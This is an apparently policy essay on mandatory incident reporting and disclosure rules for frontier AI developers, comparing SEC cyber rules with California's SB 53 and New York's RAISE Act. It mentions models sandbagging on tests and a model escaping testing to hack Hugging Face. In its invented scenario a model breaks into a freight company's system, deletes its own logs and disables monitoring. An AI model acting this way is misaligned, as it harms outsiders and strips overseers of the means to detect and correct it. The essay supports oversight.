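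Very few companies develop frontier AI. The Frontier Model Forum, their main industry body, has six members, and *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026) covers recent incidents at four companies: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. Researchers will struggle to draw conclusions from so few companies. But officials can read every report in full and ask questions about it, which the SEC can't do with thousands of annual reports.

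### Capabilities

A model that could help someone make a biological weapon is dangerous before anyone uses it for that. If companies had to disclose the risk only after a material effect, the warning would therefore come too late.

In theory, a duty to disclose can discourage companies from looking for problems, and this concern applies more strongly to dangerous AI capabilities than to break-ins. A developer may have to pay experts to test its model to learn that it could help make a pathogen, and a bad result could delay a profitable release. If the law only requires developers to publish results they already have, some may run fewer tests. Nobody has measured how large this effect is, and developers also have good reasons to test, such as avoiding a disaster that would ruin them.

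The law should therefore require certain tests as well as disclosure of the results. For each model, a developer could fill in fixed fields: the tests it ran, the results, how hard it tried to get the model to succeed, and which outsiders took part. Readers would notice a blank field more easily than an omission from free-form text. The cyber evidence for fixed fields is strong, since when the SEC asked companies to describe their processes, they mostly wrote about committees and procedures. The SEC's Investor Advisory Committee has already complained of a "lack of consistency" in companies' AI disclosures, according to Crowell & Moring's *Investor Advisory Committee Recommends SEC Disclosure Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

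Fixed tests go out of date quickly, developers can train models to pass them, and a model may recognise a test and deliberately do badly. Officials would have to replace the tests often, and developers would still need space to describe dangers that nobody had thought to list.

A developer should file a report when it releases a model, starts using it widely inside the company, or gets a test result that crosses a danger threshold. It should also have to update the report when later testing overturns an earlier conclusion, as happened when a new test showed how well Gemini 3.1 Pro could control its written reasoning. Few results would be important enough to require an update, so even developers that test constantly would rarely have to file one.

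*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, by Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), proposes sending different information to different recipients. Only governments would receive details of how developers train their models. Evidence of dangerous capabilities would also go to independent experts and to other developers that contribute information themselves. This condition gives developers a reason to take part, but it could leave a careless developer unaware that its own models pose the same danger, so officials should be able to make exceptions for urgent warnings.

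The public should at least learn that a model has crossed a danger threshold and what the developer did about it. Criminals could use this information to choose which model to try, but the added risk is small for a released model because they can experiment with it anyway. Announcing that an unreleased model has crossed the threshold could attract spies who want to steal the weights, so there is a good case for telling only officials until release.

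### Incidents

Item 1.05 caused confusion because companies had to judge materiality while they were still investigating. This finding carries over strongly to AI, since a developer would have to make the same kind of judgment under the same pressure. A trigger based on an observable event would be easier to apply. For example, an engineer can usually determine whether a model entered someone else's system without permission long before a lawyer can determine whether the incident is material to investors.

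The state AI laws also rely on difficult judgments, and the Hugging Face breach tested them. California said the breach did not meet its reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, SB 53, thinks Governor Gavin Newsom should not have vetoed Wiener's earlier, broader bill. In August, OpenAI also asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had originally opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

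*AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) suggests a much broader trigger for reporting. Before releasing a frontier model, a developer would write a structured argument that the model does not threaten national security. Any event that weakened a claim in this argument would count as an incident, even if it harmed nobody. The developer would have to tell a government agency within 24 hours, and the agency could investigate and require every relevant developer to fix the weakness.

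If the argument includes the claim that models under test cannot reach the internet, an engineer who sees one online has found a reportable incident. OpenAI staff noticed a model under test online around May 26, more than six weeks before the main breach of Hugging Face. Ortega's proposal covers only publicly released models, but he notes that developers could write similar arguments for internal ones.

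The main weakness is that developers would write the claims themselves. Hardly any event could weaken a claim as vague as "our safeguards are appropriate", so officials would have to reject vague arguments at the start.

| Event at a company | AI item proposed by Strauss and colleagues | State AI laws | Ortega's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lender's model misprices loans and wipes out a tenth of its profit | Report | No report | No report |
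| Spies copy a released frontier model's weights, with no known injury | Report only if the theft has a material effect on the developer | No report | Report if the developer had claimed the weights were secure |
| A frontier model under test breaks into an outsider's system | Report only if the break-in has a material effect on the developer | Probably no report | Report only if the proposal is extended to unreleased models |
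| Testers find that a released model can help build a weapon, contrary to the developer's claims | Report only if the finding has a material effect on the developer | No report | Report |

A short list of events would cover most of these cases. It could include theft of a model's weights, a model entering an outside system without authorisation, a model interfering with its own monitoring, and the failure of a safeguard that the developer's framework relies on.

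The industry objects that broad triggers produce too many reports. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) warns that these reports could bury the serious incidents. The Forum would leave most near misses to voluntary sharing, for which its members signed an agreement in March 2025. It published the paper in May, before the Hugging Face breach became public, and its members are the companies that would have to file.

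Anthropic's review found six troubling runs among 141,006. At that rate, a developer that ran a million tests a year would have roughly 43 to report, few enough for officials to read easily. A trigger as broad as "any attempt to deceive" might produce thousands, but developers could report those as a monthly count.

Voluntary sharing is a poor substitute for mandatory reporting. In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, Dixon and Frase (2024) studied reporting systems in healthcare, transport and cybersecurity, and found that voluntary reporting in healthcare had missed incidents and produced data that researchers couldn't compare. They recommend combining mandatory and voluntary reports with reports from the public, all using standard fields. They also propose an independent board to investigate serious incidents, as transport regulators do. Such a board would suit frontier AI because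 it would have few developers to cover, but it would have to compete with them for staff who understand the models.

The Forum is right that rules shouldn't require companies to finish investigating by the reporting deadline, as UnitedHealth's mistaken first filing showed. Developers should therefore have to report only what they know at first, then fill the gaps in compulsory updates, which the state laws lack. Writing updates takes time while staff are still fixing the problem, but the burden is modest if developers only have to complete the fields they left blank.

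*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and others (2026) on implementing California's law, also concludes that the state will need to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. Some of that information should reach the public too, because OpenAI's public announcement led Anthropic to find its own incidents.

Public disclosure can help attackers if the weakness hasn't been fixed. This risk is greater for AI than for most cyber incidents because several developers may use the same testing company or similar software. A sensible rule would have companies tell affected outsiders at once, officials within three days, and the public within a month, leaving out technical details until developers have fixed the weakness. Officials could allow a longer delay, but it should have a fixed end date.

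### Safeguards

Item 1C disclosures are the closest cyber equivalent of a developer's safety framework, since both describe how a company manages risk. The main finding about these disclosures, that their length and specificity reveal little about a company's record, should carry over to frameworks. The threat of fines gives a framework's promises more force, but it also encourages companies to word them vaguely.

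Disclosures would be harder to water down if they had to include numbers. Strauss and colleagues suggest that companies track how often their models produce harmful output and how often users "jailbreak" them, or get around their safeguards. They propose that companies use these figures internally, as signs that they may need to file a report. The figures would be more useful if developers had to publish them.

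The choice of number matters, though. Suppose a safeguard stops 99.5% of attempts to get past it. That sounds safe, but if each attempt has an independent 0.5% chance of success, someone who tries 200 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once:

1 − 0.995^200 ≈ 0.63.

The number of hours a skilled tester needed to defeat the safeguard would be more informative. Companies would optimize for it, as they would for any published measure, so testers would have to keep changing their methods.

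Someone other than the developer should do the measuring. The mining study offers moderate support for this, because its figures came from government inspectors but it is a single study of a very different industry. New York dropped outside audits from its final law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Illinois requires them, but its auditors would resemble mine inspectors only if they tried to break the safeguards themselves.

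Critics can reasonably object that such audits cost money, that an auditor picked by the developer may be lenient, and that any outsider with access to an unreleased model could leak it. Officials could choose the auditors and exempt small developers, but they can't eliminate the risk of a leak.

Publishing comparable results could also send criminals to the weakest model. If one developer's safeguards take two hours to defeat and another's take 200, attackers will prefer the first. Customers and regulators will notice the difference too, which might push the first developer to improve. Delaying publication by a month or two would give it time to do so.

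California may soon require more than disclosure. In November 2026 it released its next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). With mandatory standards, auditors could check a developer against more than its own promises.

### Protecting candid reports

Developers also have to consider who else will read their reports. On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general sued OpenAI, calling the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" because of the company's poor security practices and accusing it of misleading the public about how unsafe its products are (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI's technical report had described the warnings the company missed. The lawsuit may be justified, but other developers' lawyers will probably advise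 them to publish less about their mistakes.

The cyber evidence is mixed on whether legal risk makes disclosures vaguer. Companies at higher risk of lawsuits wrote only slightly less specific text in Item 1C of their annual reports, but the SolarWinds case gave companies a clear reason to avoid concrete claims. Legal risk may affect incident reports more than annual descriptions, because incident reports can contain admissions of fault.

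One solution is for courts not to treat a prompt and honest report as evidence of fault. Victims could still sue over the developer's conduct, use its logs and question its staff. This protection could make it harder for victims to prove their case, so it should not cover late or false reports, and victims should receive the basic facts directly.

The Frontier Model Forum also warns that developers will share less with each other if sharing can trigger a duty to report. That is a good reason to exempt routine exchanges about weaknesses. But a developer that tells competitors about a serious incident should still have to report it.

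People outside the company also need protection. SB 53 does not protect outside evaluators from retaliation for reporting a danger or helping a government investigation, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. A developer could punish a critical evaluator by refusing it access to the next model. New York's final law contains no whistleblower protections, according to MultiState.

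### An invented incident

Suppose that on February 1, 2027, a publicly traded AI developer with $10 billion in annual revenue is testing a model's hacking skills. A faulty setting leaves the model connected to the internet. The model finds a leaked password, enters a freight company's booking system and copies 300 customer records, then deletes the part of its log that shows the connection. The developer discovers this on June 1, 120 days later, while searching old test runs.

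The developer's lawyers first consider Item 1.05, which covers events that endanger the reporting company's own systems or data. The freight company's records don't qualify, but the deleted log might. The lawyers must also decide whether the incident is material. The clean-up costs $3 million, or 0.03% of revenue, but a government customer may cancel a large contract. If the developer decides on June 8 that Item 1.05 applies and the incident is material, it must file by June 14, day 133. If it decides otherwise, or isn't a listed company, it files nothing under this item.

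Under SB 53 and the RAISE Act, the break-in alone isn't reportable, because it injured nobody. Deleting the log may count as deceiving the developer, but that is reportable only if the developer also concludes that the incident shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Given California's view of the Hugging Face breach, the developer could reasonably conclude that it need not report.

Now suppose the model also switched off the monitoring of other tests, and staff realise on June 1 that it could do the same during an attack on a power grid. They reasonably believe this is a critical safety incident. If the model also falls within New York's jurisdiction, the developer must report to New York by June 4 (day 123) and to California by June 16 (day 135). Neither law requires the developer to tell the freight company, which can't warn its 300 customers until someone tells it.

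The state laws ask for only four pieces of information. A more useful report could still fit on one page:

| Field | Developer's answer | Do the state laws ask for it? | Who should see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of incident | February 1, 2027 | Yes | Everyone |
| Date and means of discovery | June 1, in a search of old test runs | No | Everyone |
| Why it qualifies | The model entered an outside system and disabled monitoring | Yes | Everyone |
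| What happened | The model used a leaked password to copy 300 customer records | Yes | Everyone |
| Was it linked to internal use? | Yes, a test before release | Yes | Everyone |
| Who was affected, and do they know? | A freight company, told on June 1; it has not yet told its customers | No | Everyone, without names |
| Which safeguards failed? | The internet block and the log monitor | No | Officials and other developers until fixed |
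| Search for similar cases | 80,000 runs checked, two more found | No | Everyone |
| What is still unknown? | Whether the records went anywhere else | No | Everyone |
| Next update | June 30, or sooner if the developer finds the answer | No | Everyone |

An official would learn the most about a developer's monitoring from the fields about discovery and similar cases. If several developers took months to notice such incidents, the official would know that monitoring needed attention.

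Officials hear about this incident after 123 days under New York's deadline and 135 under California's, and the developer takes 120 of those days to notice it. Replacing California's deadline with New York's would save 12 days. Detecting the incident 10% faster would also save 12 days, and halving the detection time would save 60. Deadlines matter more when detection is fast. If the developer had noticed after a week, New York would have heard on day 10 and California on day 22. California's deadline would then account for 15 of the 22 days.

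The law could speed up detection directly by requiring developers to keep test logs and search them every month. Fines for failing to search would also reduce the incentive not to look. Searching would be expensive for developers that run millions of tests, but software can do much of it.

### Why share prices will reveal little

Share prices are unlikely to show how well an AI disclosure rule works for frontier developers, because there would be too few reports to study. Researchers judged the cyber rule this way and will probably want to do the same for AI. But if six listed developers each filed two reports, a study would have only 12. If returns varied as much as Block found after cyber reports, the study could reliably detect an average fall only if it was at least about 6.7%.

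If the true average fall were 2%, a company worth $500 billion would lose $10 billion, yet the study would have less than a one-in-five chance of finding a statistically significant result. Large companies' shares are usually steadier than those of the small companies in Block's data, but even with half the spread, the study could reliably detect only falls of about 3.4% or more. The reports would also provide less evidence than 12 unrelated ones, because AI companies' shares often move together.

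If an AI disclosure item also covered deployers, companies could file many more reports, and researchers might then be able to tell from share prices whether investors learned from them. Share prices still wouldn't measure harm to outsiders such as the freight company's customers.

Other measures would be more useful for judging whether a rule warns people and changes conduct. Officials could track how long developers take to detect incidents, how often victims notice first, and whether other developers fix a weakness after one of them reports it. Recorded detection times could also fall because developers had stopped finding their older incidents. To check, officials could have an evaluator hide a harmless, simulated break-in in a developer's test logs and measure how long the developer takes to find it.
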